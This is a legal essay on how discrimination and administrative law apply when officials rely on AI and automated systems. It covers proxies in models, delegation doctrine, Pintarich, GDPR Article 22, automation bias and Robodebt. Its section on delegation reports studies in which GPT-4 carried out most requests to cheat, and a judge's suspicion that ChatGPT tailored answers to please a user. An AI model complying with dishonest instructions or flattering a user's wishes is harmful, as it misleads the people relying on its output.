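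Edward's opponent could test the model in a way that isn't possible with a human decision-maker, by changing only the first name on an application and running it again. If the recommendation changes, the model is probably responding to sex itself. Removing only the career gap would show how much that matters. The judge in the NEH case made a rougher comparison. ChatGPT had answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans and no for a project on war literature with veterans in West Texas. The projects differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled test. Even a perfect test of the model would not show why Edward used it.

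Suppose the test shows that the model was guessing each applicant's sex from the first name and marking women down. Edward did not know. *Feeney* seems to protect him, but the attribution test from the NEH case may not protect the county. If the county adopted the model's classifications, and one of them was by sex, it arguably classified people by sex without anyone meaning to. That argument would go well beyond the NEH case, in which the explanations mentioned race openly and Fox endorsed some of them in his testimony. It doesn't work for an ordinary proxy like the career gap, because the model has not sorted anyone by sex.

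Fox's request for explanations also produced much of the evidence against the government. If he had asked only for a yes or no, the grant holders would have had the answers but not the sentences about Black children and Jewish writers. Officials who want to avoid creating such evidence therefore have a reason not to ask a model for explanations. That is a bad incentive, because they ought to be checking the model's work.

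### Rules about effects

Some laws do not require proof of purpose. Title VII, the main federal statute on discrimination at work, covers public employers and also bans some practices that have a disparate impact, meaning that they disadvantage one group more than another. A woman Edward rejected could use the table to bring such a claim. The county would then have to show that the model's criterion was related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if it did, she could win by showing that the county had refused to adopt a less harmful alternative. Without proof of intentional discrimination, though, she could recover lost pay but not compensatory or punitive damages.

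If Edward had used the same question to choose which small businesses received a grant, she would probably have no federal claim based on effects. Title VI, which bars discrimination in federally funded programmes, covers race, colour and national origin, but not sex. Even over race, people have been unable to sue under Title VI for effects alone since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), which left federal agencies to enforce the effects rules.

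But in April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told those agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules under Title VI. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so individuals can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII and, as the Supreme Court held in 2015, under the Fair Housing Act. Outside employment and housing, someone harmed by a proxy in an official's model must usually prove discriminatory purpose unless state law also bars discriminatory effects. Illinois, for instance, forbids state and local government bodies to use criteria that have the effect of discriminating by race, colour, national origin or gender.

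An official who discovers a proxy also has to be careful about how he corrects it. If the model had marked down postcodes where mostly Black applicants lived, Edward could tell it to ignore postcodes, but if he told it to recommend equal shares of Black and white applicants, he would be classifying people by race himself. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), which the judge in the NEH case discussed, the Supreme Court said that the Constitution "almost never permits" government to discriminate by race. The state in *Callais* had been trying to comply with a civil rights statute. Under the Constitution, Edward is therefore safer leaving the proxy in place than correcting it by racial balancing.

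### What people ask machines to do

Someone who writes a neutral prompt may have no improper aim, or may hope that the model will do what he does not want to ask for. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how people behave when they can leave such things unsaid, in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. Some reported the number themselves, while others had a machine report it and instructed the machine in one of three ways.

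| Who reported, and on what instruction | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant, without a machine | About 95% |
| A machine, following the participant's rule for each number | About 75% |
| A machine, trained on honest or dishonest examples that the participant chose | About half |
| A machine, given a goal between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

Participants cheated more when they did not have to spell out the cheating. Nearly everyone was honest when reporting alone, so most of those who chose profit probably would not have lied if they had reported alone. An official's clean record in her own work may therefore be poor evidence of what she would ask a machine to do.

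The team also let people write instructions in ordinary language, which is closer to what Fox did. Some participants hinted at cheating. According to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), one told the machine to do the right thing but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". In these studies, people did not consistently request more cheating from machines than from human assistants. Vagueness had its clearest effect when people set a goal for the machine, which officials may do less often than write a prompt.

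In the die-roll task, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, carried out 93% of the requests for full cheating, while human assistants carried out 42%. In a tax game, where participants earned money and then had their income reported for them, the figures were 61% and 26%. Warnings against the specific kind of cheating reduced compliance but usually did not end it. Newer models may behave differently. If an official hints to a junior colleague that she wants something improper done, the colleague may refuse, or at least ask what she means, and a model seems less likely to do either.

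The judge in the NEH case thought ChatGPT might have done something similar, inferring from Fox's repeated questions that he wanted reasons to end grants and supplying them to please him. She had no direct evidence of this, and the wording of Fox's question, "relate at all", was so broad that it might explain the odd answers on its own. But if she was right, a user's wishes can shape the output even when the prompt does not state them.

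A vague instruction is strong evidence of bad intent only when there was no proper way to carry it out, or when the official already knew how the model would respond. In the die-roll task, a machine told to pursue profit could earn more only by lying, so anyone who understood the task knew what the setting would do. But Edward's question can be answered honestly in many ways, and so can a request to find savings in a budget. These experiments therefore don't show that an official who gave a vague instruction probably meant harm.

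The legal effect of the same vagueness also depends on the rule. A participant who chose profit was practically certain that the machine would misreport the roll, which would count as knowledge under the Model Penal Code, so vagueness would not protect him from a charge of knowingly submitting a false report. It might well protect an official accused of discrimination, because under *Feeney* even certainty about the result is not purpose.

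In discrimination cases, the best evidence may be the official's earlier prompts. Suppose Edward first asked the model which applicants were qualified and received a list that was half women. He then asked who would "fit in with the team", whose members were mostly men, and kept rewording the question until few women were left. None of the prompts mentions sex, but the sequence suggests that he was trying to reduce the number of women. Under the *Arlington Heights* factors, judges already consider the events leading up to a decision. When an official has used a model, the chat history may record those events, if someone has kept it.

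## Who made the decision: delegation and the missing human mind

Asking why an official acted assumes that an official made the decision. That may be untrue if software produced the answer and a person merely passed it on. Administrative lawyers worried about who had really made a decision long before computers, because a statute usually gives a power to a particular person or body. A decision by anyone else can be unlawful even if it is sensible and everyone acted honestly.

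### The person the statute names

Someone to whom Parliament has given a power cannot pass it on unless the statute allows it. Lawyers express this rule in the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate cannot delegate". Law360 Canada's *AI use by tribunals and judges* predicts that the maxim will matter more and more in challenges to decisions made by AI. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains in *AI and Public Law* (2025) that the rule exists because someone who improperly delegates a decision may also "shuffle off responsibility" for it.

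An official can sign a decision that, legally, someone else made. In *Lavender* (1970), an English housing minister refused a company permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court held that he had let his colleague decide, even though he had issued the refusal himself. A minister who refused whenever a model recommended refusal would be open to the same challenge.

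Ministers could not do their jobs if the rule against delegation had no exceptions. In *Carltona* (1943), a company complained that a civil servant, rather than the minister, had decided to requisition its factory during the war. The Court of Appeal reasoned that a minister has too many functions to attend to each in person, and that Parliament can hold him to account for what his officials do. Illingworth's *Medieval institutions* explains that the official is the minister's "alter ego" and not a delegate, so her decision is "constitutionally the decision of the Minister himself".

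It is unclear whether this principle covers software. Both of the court's reasons seem to apply to it, since no minister could personally check thousands of claims, and he can answer to Parliament for a computer system as well as for his staff. But *Carltona* concerned officials who exercised judgement on the minister's behalf, and Sales warns public bodies not to assume that it extends to an automated system. For benefits, Parliament did not rely on *Carltona* but expressly provided in the Social Security Act 1998 that a computer may make the minister's decisions if one of his officers is responsible for its operation. That clause would have been unnecessary if *Carltona* plainly applied to computers, though drafters sometimes include such clauses to be safe.

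An official who keeps a decision for herself can still go wrong by "fettering her discretion", which means binding herself in advance. In *British Oxygen* (1971), a ministry refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25. The company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the policy because the ministry had been willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. If a model applies the same formula to every file, somebody must be able to consider what the formula leaves out. Sales suggests that it may be unlawful to automate a discretionary power without oversight by the person who holds it. He also points out that consistency is valuable, and that people sometimes have a right to be treated according to a published policy.

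American agency heads can usually pass work to their own staff, but they need permission from Congress to hand decisions to outsiders. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court stopped the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from letting state commissions decide which parts of telephone companies' networks had to be shared. Yet in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed the FCC to rely on a private company's estimates when setting a levy, because the FCC kept the final say.

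The vendor of a model is an outsider to the agency, though the model itself is neither staff nor an outside body. If the vendor sets the score at which payments stop and the agency cannot inspect or change that score, the agency has arguably delegated the decision to the vendor. Whoever uses the model must also have the authority to make the decision, which the cost-cutting employees in the humanities grants case lacked.

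### The letter nobody read

Joseph Pintarich filed several years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told him he owed $1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an official in Hobart, who discussed it with the accountant and Pintarich.

On 8 December the office sent Pintarich a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. The sum was about $318,000 less than the total on his account. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later denied having waived the rest, and in 2016 it agreed to waive only part of the interest.

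According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Celantano produced the letter by typing some details into a "template bulk issue letter", and he never read the result. He testified that he did not know it would mention interest. He had not yet considered the request to waive the interest, and he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to grant it. According to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*, the system did not let him customise the text.

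All three judges agreed that Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington ruled against him, holding that a decision to waive interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of it. Nobody at the tax office had reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision to waive it, despite what the letter said.

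The majority took this test from a case about whether a refugee tribunal could still consider papers that arrived after its member had signed his decision. Justice Kerr, dissenting, objected that nobody in that case doubted that a person had thought about the matter. He accepted that the test described how officials usually decide, but thought that this "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He also cited a Western Australian case in which two organisations wanted to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. By granting one a permit, the council had decided to refuse the other, even if nobody had thought separately about the refusal.

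Kerr would have asked whether the official was doing his normal work and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. On this view, Celantano was like someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it unread. Kerr was also concerned about the bank, which had lent Pintarich the money relying on the letter.

The majority's best point is that the statute let the tax office waive interest only if it was "satisfied" of certain things, and nobody had been. But that is a reason to call the decision unlawful, not to say that no decision was made. Australian law sometimes allows an agency to treat a seriously flawed decision as void and decide again. Kerr noted that the tax office had chosen not to make that argument, which would have required a judge to consider how serious the flaw was. Under the majority's approach, the office needed only to show what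 Celantano had been thinking.

A citizen cannot tell this from a letter, because the agency holds the evidence. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such cases "unlikely to arise very often". Kerr doubted this, given how much officials now depend on automated systems. According to The Tax Institute (2018), the High Court refused to hear a further appeal that October. Its commentator thought that debating whether a decision existed was of no practical help in running a modern tax system. Even a senior tax official called the office's refusal "a bad look", and an article about the case, *It is a bad look*, took its title from the remark.

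Pintarich also tried to argue on appeal that the letter was a contract, or that the tax office could not go back on a promise he had relied on. The judges said it was too late, because the office would have called different evidence if he had raised these points at trial. Someone in his position could still raise them at trial in a future case.

The majority's test can also help citizens. A person who receives a computer-generated demand for money could argue that nobody decided she owed it. The argument is less useful to someone whose application a computer has refused, because if she wins, she must still wait for a decision, and she may be unable to use an appeal process that only covers decisions.

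### Counting the computer's act as the official's

Parliament can avoid this problem by declaring that a computer's result counts as an official's decision. By 2024 Australia had 46 provisions that let a computer make administrative decisions, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission from the University of Technology Sydney.

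The bill that Brennan and her colleagues criticised went further. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disability support, processes more than 660,000 claims a day. Under the bill, the scheme's chief executive can arrange for computer programs to take certain decisions, and each decision is "treated, for all purposes, as administrative action taken by the CEO". The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) says this can include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026).

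The scheme can pay a claim only if the chief executive is "satisfied" that, among other things, the claimant made it in time. Being satisfied is a state of mind, which a program cannot have, but a program can check whether a claim met the deadline. The department's explanation is therefore less strange than it sounds. Before automating a judgement like this, the chief executive must publish a procedure listing circumstances that a program can detect and the outcome that will *always* follow from each. Any other case goes to a person.

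A human mind is therefore still involved, but earlier. The chief executive decides how she would judge every case of a certain kind, and the program applies her answer. Without the statute, a court might call this fettering her discretion.

Brennan and colleagues think discretion generally should not be automated unless doing so clearly benefits the person affected. They also complained that, in the bill as it stood in May, only the chief executive could replace a wrong automated decision with a better one, so a caseworker who spotted a mistake could not correct it.

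Suppose Greg, a technician, secretly alters the program so that it rejects every claim from a provider he has quarrelled with. The provider accuses the scheme of bad faith. The statute treats the rejections as the chief executive's decisions, but she bore the provider no malice and may never have heard of it. Australian judges treat bad faith as a personal fault in the decision-maker, and the statute does not attribute Greg's malice to her.

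The provider would do better to argue that the program departed from the published procedure, because that argument does not require proof of anyone's state of mind. It could also sue Greg for misfeasance in public office. Greg would probably say that he was only a technician and had no power over claims. A judge should reject that argument, because Greg used his job to determine which claims the scheme paid.

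If the chief executive had written the procedure in order to harm the provider, a court would look at her intent when she wrote it, and the published text would be evidence against her. If a model had learned the same pattern from old data, it would be harder to find a culprit, because nobody would have chosen the rule. The requirement to publish a procedure may therefore be the best safeguard in the legislation. If the legislation merely attributed a learned model's results to the chief executive, a court would know whose decision it was but might have nobody's reasons to examine.

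### How much the human has to do

Most agencies keep a person in the process, which raises the question of how much that person must contribute. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for explicit consent, contracts that require such processing, and laws that authorise it with safeguards.

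Read literally, the article might not apply if a person clicked a button at the end. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. A bank had refused a loan to a woman whom SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. They reasoned that the woman would otherwise have no effective protection, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In that case a poor score nearly always led to a refusal, so the judges did not have to say how much reliance counts as drawing strongly.

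The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers can specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Most automated decisions are allowed if the person affected can find out about them, comment, challenge them and ask for a human to intervene. The rules are stricter for decisions that use sensitive information such as health records, which benefit files often contain.

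Sales offers a fuller test for the rule against delegation. An official's use of an automated system could be lawful if she can show that her oversight was more than token, that she had the authority and competence to change the result, and that she considered all the relevant data.

Australia has no general test yet. In 2023, after the Robodebt scandal, a royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions. The government held a public consultation that ended on 15 January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports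 that the government was unlikely to support the bill because the government was still working on its own safeguards.

Agencies can describe a process as human when it hardly is. Under a model the NDIS announced in 2025, staff interview a disabled person and a tool called I-CAN generates the support plan. An assessor who thinks the plan is wrong cannot change it and can only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. A spokesperson said this was "not an automated system" because trained assessors carry out the interviews. Brennan and colleagues reply that a person's involvement makes a process less automated only if that person has real power over the outcome.

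### Two hundred approvals a day

Fiona, a benefits caseworker, can approve or change a model's recommendation to pay or refuse each claim. She gets through 200 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or one every two minutes and 15 seconds. At 250 words a minute, she could read about 560 words in that time, which is less than two pages of a 40-page file.

| Test | What it asks | How Fiona does |
|---|---|---|
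| Majority in *Pintarich* | Did an official reach a conclusion and express it? | Probably passes, because she means each click |
| Sales on delegation | Did she have authority, competence and all the relevant data in mind? | Has authority, but cannot have considered the whole file |
| GDPR after *SCHUFA* | Does the outcome draw strongly on the model? | Almost certainly yes, so Article 22 applies |
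| UK's 2025 Act | Was there meaningful human involvement? | Probably not, though the Act does not define it |

The *Pintarich* test is the easiest for Fiona to pass, although it seems to require the most from the human mind. She must reach a conclusion, but apparently not a careful one. The other tests come closer to testing whether her presence made any difference.

The number of recommendations she changes means little by itself, though her agency might point to it. If she changes two a day and those are the model's only mistakes, she is an excellent check. If the model makes 20 mistakes a day, she misses at least 18. The agency can find out which is true by having someone with more time review a random sample of the claims she approved.

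It also cannot rely on Fiona being sceptical. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, review research suggesting that busy people may lean on an automated system even when they do not trust it much. The risk also grows when the output is hard to check. Having too little work can have a similar effect, because people stop paying attention.

The evidence about officials is mixed. In three Dutch studies with 2,854 participants, people were no more likely to follow a numerical prediction when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a human expert. Civil servants followed the algorithm less, possibly because of a recent scandal over a benefits algorithm. But in one study, participants were more likely to rely on a low score when it belonged to a teacher with a Moroccan name. Fiona might check the model less when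 it confirms a prejudice.

Kazim and Tomlinson suggest that an official who follows an automated prompt without thinking may fetter her discretion or breach her duty to find out the relevant facts. When they wrote, courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias.

It would help if Fiona did not have to approve every claim. Suppose 190 of her 200 claims are straightforward and the model recommends paying them. If the law let the system pay those automatically, she would have 45 minutes for each of the ten proposed refusals, almost enough to read the whole file. Although the process would formally be more automated, she would have more influence over the decisions that hurt people.

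### The judge who allegedly left it to AI

Judges also hold a power that the law gives them personally. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man with a case before a state judge sued her in federal court in Nevada, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI for a ruling. Judges have absolute immunity from damages for judicial acts, but he argued that a ruling made "without any discretionary human thought" was not a judicial act, and that she had acted without jurisdiction by delegating all of her work.

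Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the plaintiff's claim on 12 August 2026. She assumed that his allegation was true but held that the state judge was immune, because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and this ruling concerned his case before that judge. He had also cited no authority that relying on AI deprived the state judge of jurisdiction. Eugene Volokh, who reported the decision for Reason, points out that a litigant can still appeal or pursue a disciplinary complaint in the state system.

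The man argued, much as the majority reasoned in *Pintarich*, that there was no decision without thought. His argument failed because American courts decide whether an act is judicial by the kind of act it is, not by how the judge reached the result. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter without holding a hearing or telling the girl. The Supreme Court held that he was immune. A judge who relied on ChatGPT would be unlikely to get less protection.

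There is a good reason for judicial immunity. Anyone who loses a case might accuse the judge of malice or laziness, and judges who had to defend themselves might start deciding cases to avoid lawsuits. But an appeal is a weak remedy for someone whose complaint is that nobody thought about his case. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court criticised judges who copy findings of fact drafted by the winning side, but said that the findings still belong to the court and stand unless they are clearly wrong. If appeal judges treat AI-drafted findings the same way, a ruling that no human considered could survive because it happened to be correct.

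Litigants are most likely to discover the problem when the model makes an obvious mistake. In 2025 two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew error-filled rulings and later acknowledged that their staff had used AI tools to help draft them.

### Asking officials what they were thinking

In the United States, a claimant who suspects that nobody read her file usually can't question the official who decided her case. The rule comes from *United States v. Morgan* (1941), a dispute over what agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. The trial court had let the agents' lawyers question the Secretary of Agriculture at length about how he had studied the evidence and consulted his staff. The Supreme Court said this should never have happened, because courts should not "probe the mental processes" of a Secretary any more than those of a judge.

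In an earlier round of the same dispute, in 1936, the Court had said that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the official must consider the evidence. American law therefore requires officials to think about the case but makes it very hard to prove that they didn't. In 1974, for example, a federal appeals court refused to allow questioning of a new head of the Food and Drug Administration who had signed complex rules on vitamins within about two weeks of taking office.

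A claimant can overcome the rule with a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. Courts may also seek an explanation from officials who gave no reasons at the time, as the Supreme Court held in *Overton Park* (1971). But documents can make questioning unnecessary. The Commerce Secretary said he added a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights. The Supreme Court blocked lawyers from questioning him under oath, but emails and other records showed he had wanted the question long before anyone gave him that reason. In 2019 the Court rejected his explanation as contrived.

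Computer logs could work in the same way. If Fiona's log shows that she approved 200 claims and opened three files, a court can conclude, without asking what was in her mind, that she did not read the rest. In a similar example from outside government, ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected through an automated system.

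Prompts are closer to an official's thoughts, and agency lawyers will say that a prompt is like a note to an assistant, which American courts often protect as part of an agency's private deliberations. That argument is plausible when an official types half-formed ideas into a chatbot, but much less so when she asks the model the same question about every file, because the question then works like a rule. The model's answers should be easier to obtain than either kind of prompt, since they are part of the material the official had in front of her.

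This evidence may be hard to get, because a court may not order the logs released without a strong showing of bad faith, which the claimant may be unable to make without them. A freedom of information request or a whistleblower can sometimes solve this problem, provided that the agency kept the records.

Logs can show that an official did not think about a decision better than they can show why. If a log showed about two minutes for each approval, a court could conclude that Fiona's agency had left the decisions to the model. That would be enough to set them aside if the law required her judgement. It would not prove that she was dishonest, because she may have had too many files.

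English claimants face a different obstacle, because judicial review there normally runs on written evidence, with no questioning of witnesses and no general right to documents. Instead, the public body owes the court a duty of candour, which requires it to explain all the relevant facts. Sales expects judges to need more technical evidence about automated systems, and perhaps to hear the two sides' experts questioned. He also thinks they should be wary of reasons an agency supplies after the decision, especially when the responsible official cannot explain the system's result. Cornerstone Barristers' *Decision making machines uses and abuses of AI in public law* (2026), a presentation for public lawyers, lists an "AI duty of candour" among the changes they may notice within a year. If judges adopt such a duty, an agency like Fiona's might have to tell the court that a model recommended the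 refusal and that she had two minutes to consider it.

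## Knowledge divided among many officials: Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

A log can show what one official read, but a large public programme involves many officials. A government lawyer may know that a method is unlawful without knowing that anyone uses it, while the staff who use it may never have seen her advice. Courts and investigators faced this problem in two welfare scandals. In Australia, a scheme known as Robodebt billed hundreds of thousands of people for debts that the government had no legal basis to claim. In the Netherlands, the tax office ruined thousands of families by treating parents as fraudsters.

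### Whose mind counts in misfeasance

In England and Australia, people harmed by officials who knowingly exceed their powers can sue for misfeasance in public office. The leading English case is *Three Rivers* (2000). Depositors who lost their money when the international bank BCCI collapsed in 1991 accused officials at the Bank of England, which had licensed BCCI, of knowingly failing in their duty to supervise it.

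The House of Lords held that an official who does not act in order to injure somebody is liable only if he knows, or is subjectively reckless about, both his lack of power and the probable injury to the claimant or a group the claimant belongs to. An official can also be liable for deliberately deciding not to act. The depositors' claim went to trial in 2004 and collapsed in 2005, after 256 days in court.

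In the leading Australian case, *Northern Territory v Mengel* (1995), two inspectors told the Mengel family that they could not move their cattle because of a suspected disease, and the family lost money on delayed sales. The inspectors had no power to impose the restriction, but they did not know that. The High Court held that it was not enough that they ought to have known.

The majority in *Mengel* described an act that the official knows is beyond his power and that carries a foreseeable risk of harm. The more recent summary by Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, is closer to the English test. Under it, the official must intend the harm, know that it is likely, or be consciously indifferent to the risk of it.

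Under either version, the claimant has to show that a single official had all of this state of mind. In 2007, in a claim against the London borough of Southwark, the English Court of Appeal said that a claimant would normally need to identify the people who had acted recklessly. If one official knew a practice was unlawful and another carried it out in good faith, the claimant has not proved the tort against either. Once he proves it against one official, damages are easier to collect, because an employer is vicariously liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work.

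### Dividing by 26

Robodebt ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. The government compared the fortnightly earnings reported by people on benefits with the tax office's annual figures. The system divided each person's annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight, a method officials called income averaging. By law, however, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight.

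Suppose, using simplified rules, that a benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Helen earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, a total of A$26,000. She then loses her job, claims the benefit for 13 fortnights and truthfully reports earning nothing during that time.

| | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Helen's income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
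| Benefit due each fortnight | A$600 | A$100 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$6,500 |

Suppose Ivan earned the same wages in the same months, but claimed the benefit while he was working and hid his income. He owes A$7,800, the full amount he received, but averaging produces a bill for A$6,500, the same as Helen's. The method is reliable only for people who earn the same amount all year, and people who move on and off benefits are the least likely to do so.

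Helen would have received a letter asking her to explain the difference. In an early pilot, 60% of people did not respond. If she did not reply with enough information, the system would have treated the average as her real income, and the government would have demanded the money. It could then have taken the money from her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account. Officials had long used averaging as a last resort, after staff had looked for better evidence and failed to find it, but Robodebt left out the search.

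Robodebt applied a fixed rule that any official could have tested with a calculator. It was not AI in the sense of a model that learns from data, so nobody could claim that the method was too opaque to understand, as an official might with a learned model. The dispute over what officials knew was mostly about the law, and about who had told whom that the system used averaging at all.

### What the government had been told

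Two departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. The Department of Human Services (the payments department) paid the benefits and ran the scheme. The Department of Social Services (the policy department) was responsible for what the law allowed.

In late 2014 the policy department's own lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, in a written brief that the plan would need a change in the law. He agreed that the two departments should develop it. By March, the version for Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was necessary. It said, "The new approach will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated." A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

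After the scheme began, a tribunal that heard benefit appeals repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. Terry Carney, an academic lawyer, made one of these rulings in March 2017 and then criticised the scheme publicly. The government did not stop using the method until the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that it was unlawful. By then, according to Beach, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

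### How evidence of knowledge changed the settlement

A group of recipients sued in November 2019. They first claimed negligence and unjust enrichment, which lets people recover money that someone else has no right to keep. Neither claim requires proof that an official knew the scheme was unlawful. They later also alleged that the government had known, to support a claim for extra damages.

In June 2021 Justice Murphy approved a settlement of about A$112 million over Robodebt. He called the scheme a "shameful chapter" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. He wrote that, given the choice, one should usually infer a mistake rather than a conspiracy.

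Then a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, obtained thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. Its head, Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Two members of the class sought to appeal against the 2021 settlement, arguing that the new evidence supported a claim for misfeasance. The government negotiated, and on 23 June 2026 Beach set aside the earlier orders by consent, let the claimants add misfeasance to their case and approved a further A$475 million in compensation, more than four times the original sum.

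The misfeasance claim concerned the holders of five senior posts, including the head of the payments department and its chief lawyer. No court has tried it. Beach weighed its chances of success to decide whether the settlement was fair, and did not find any official liable. He warned that the elements of the tort are "not easily made out", and said that a trial would have largely involved inferring from documents what each official was thinking. He thought the case was stronger for the period after the start of 2017, when officials kept the scheme going although its problems had become well known. He also thought that making the government answer for its officials would have been "smooth sailing".

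The size of the increase suggests that evidence about officials' knowledge added a lot to the settlement's value, although the new settlement also reflects the cost and risk of more litigation. It covers some people the first one left out, such as those who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, eligible people can choose a fixed payment, due between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment, with payments starting in mid-2028. The fixed payments are A$1,750 or A$1,000. Someone like Helen, if she had paid, would get A$1,750 without having to prove harm.

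### Six people, two findings of corruption

Holmes also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which first decided not to investigate. It reconsidered after its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, then led the inquiry. The Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) gives her conclusions. Kilgour had to decide on the balance of probabilities whether each person had acted dishonestly, with stronger proof required for more serious accusations.

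| Person | Role | Kilgour's view of what the person knew | Corrupt conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | Manager in the payments department | Knew that the scheme depended on averaging when he told the policy department otherwise | Yes |
| Serena Wilson | A deputy head of the policy department | Knew that a written answer to a watchdog was misleading | Yes |
| Catherine Halbert | Senior official in the policy department | Helped to prepare the same answer but believed it | No |
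| Annette Musolino | Chief lawyer of the payments department | Repeated a legal mistake that her staff had made | No |
| Kathryn Campbell | Head of the payments department | Did not notice that the Cabinet proposal had changed | No |
| Scott Morrison | Minister, later prime minister | Relied on officials' assurance that no new law was necessary | No |

Withnell told two policy officials at a meeting on 27 February 2015 that there would be no averaging, and had the Cabinet proposal rewritten to match. He later testified that he had believed this, except for rare cases that staff would examine by hand. Kilgour rejected his account because the department could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand, while the proposal covered about 867,000 over three years. The projected savings of A$1.2 billion were impossible without automatic averaging. A manager's budget can thus be better evidence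 of what he expected a system to do than his description of it.

Even so, Kilgour did not find that Withnell had meant to mislead Cabinet about the law. He had admitted thinking that automatic averaging was unlawful, but she thought his emails and his colleagues' evidence suggested otherwise. Two of those colleagues honestly believed that it was no different in principle from the old practice of averaging as a last resort, and they might have persuaded him. He therefore hid a fact he knew about the system from the policy department, but may have been wrong about its legal significance.

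The contrast between Wilson and Halbert is the clearest example of divided knowledge. In early 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked the policy department for its legal advice on averaging. The department at first sent only a new opinion, which supported the scheme, and left out the one from 2014. Wilson conceded that she was probably the one who left it out. When the Ombudsman asked again, the department sent the 2014 advice and said that no change in the law was necessary because the payments department had adjusted its plans.

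Wilson said that she had accepted the plan in 2015 only because Malisa Golightly, a colleague in the payments department, had assured her that it would not use averaging. By January 2017 Wilson knew that it did. Halbert had taken over responsibility for the subject only a few weeks earlier and had to reconstruct events from old emails, which suggested that the plan had changed. She proposed the wording about an adjustment, and Wilson approved the answer. Kilgour found that Halbert had made an honest mistake, but that Wilson had been deceptive in approving the sentence.

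The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme was consistent with the law. Musolino, the payments department's chief lawyer, said this had reassured her. In 2018 she told the new head of her department that a settled legal principle let officials rely on the best evidence available. No such principle justified the scheme. Holmes had inferred that an experienced lawyer must have known this, but Kilgour noted that the mistake came from specialist lawyers on Musolino's staff. Musolino had also proposed inviting the Ombudsman back for another review, which would have been odd if she thought the scheme unlawful.

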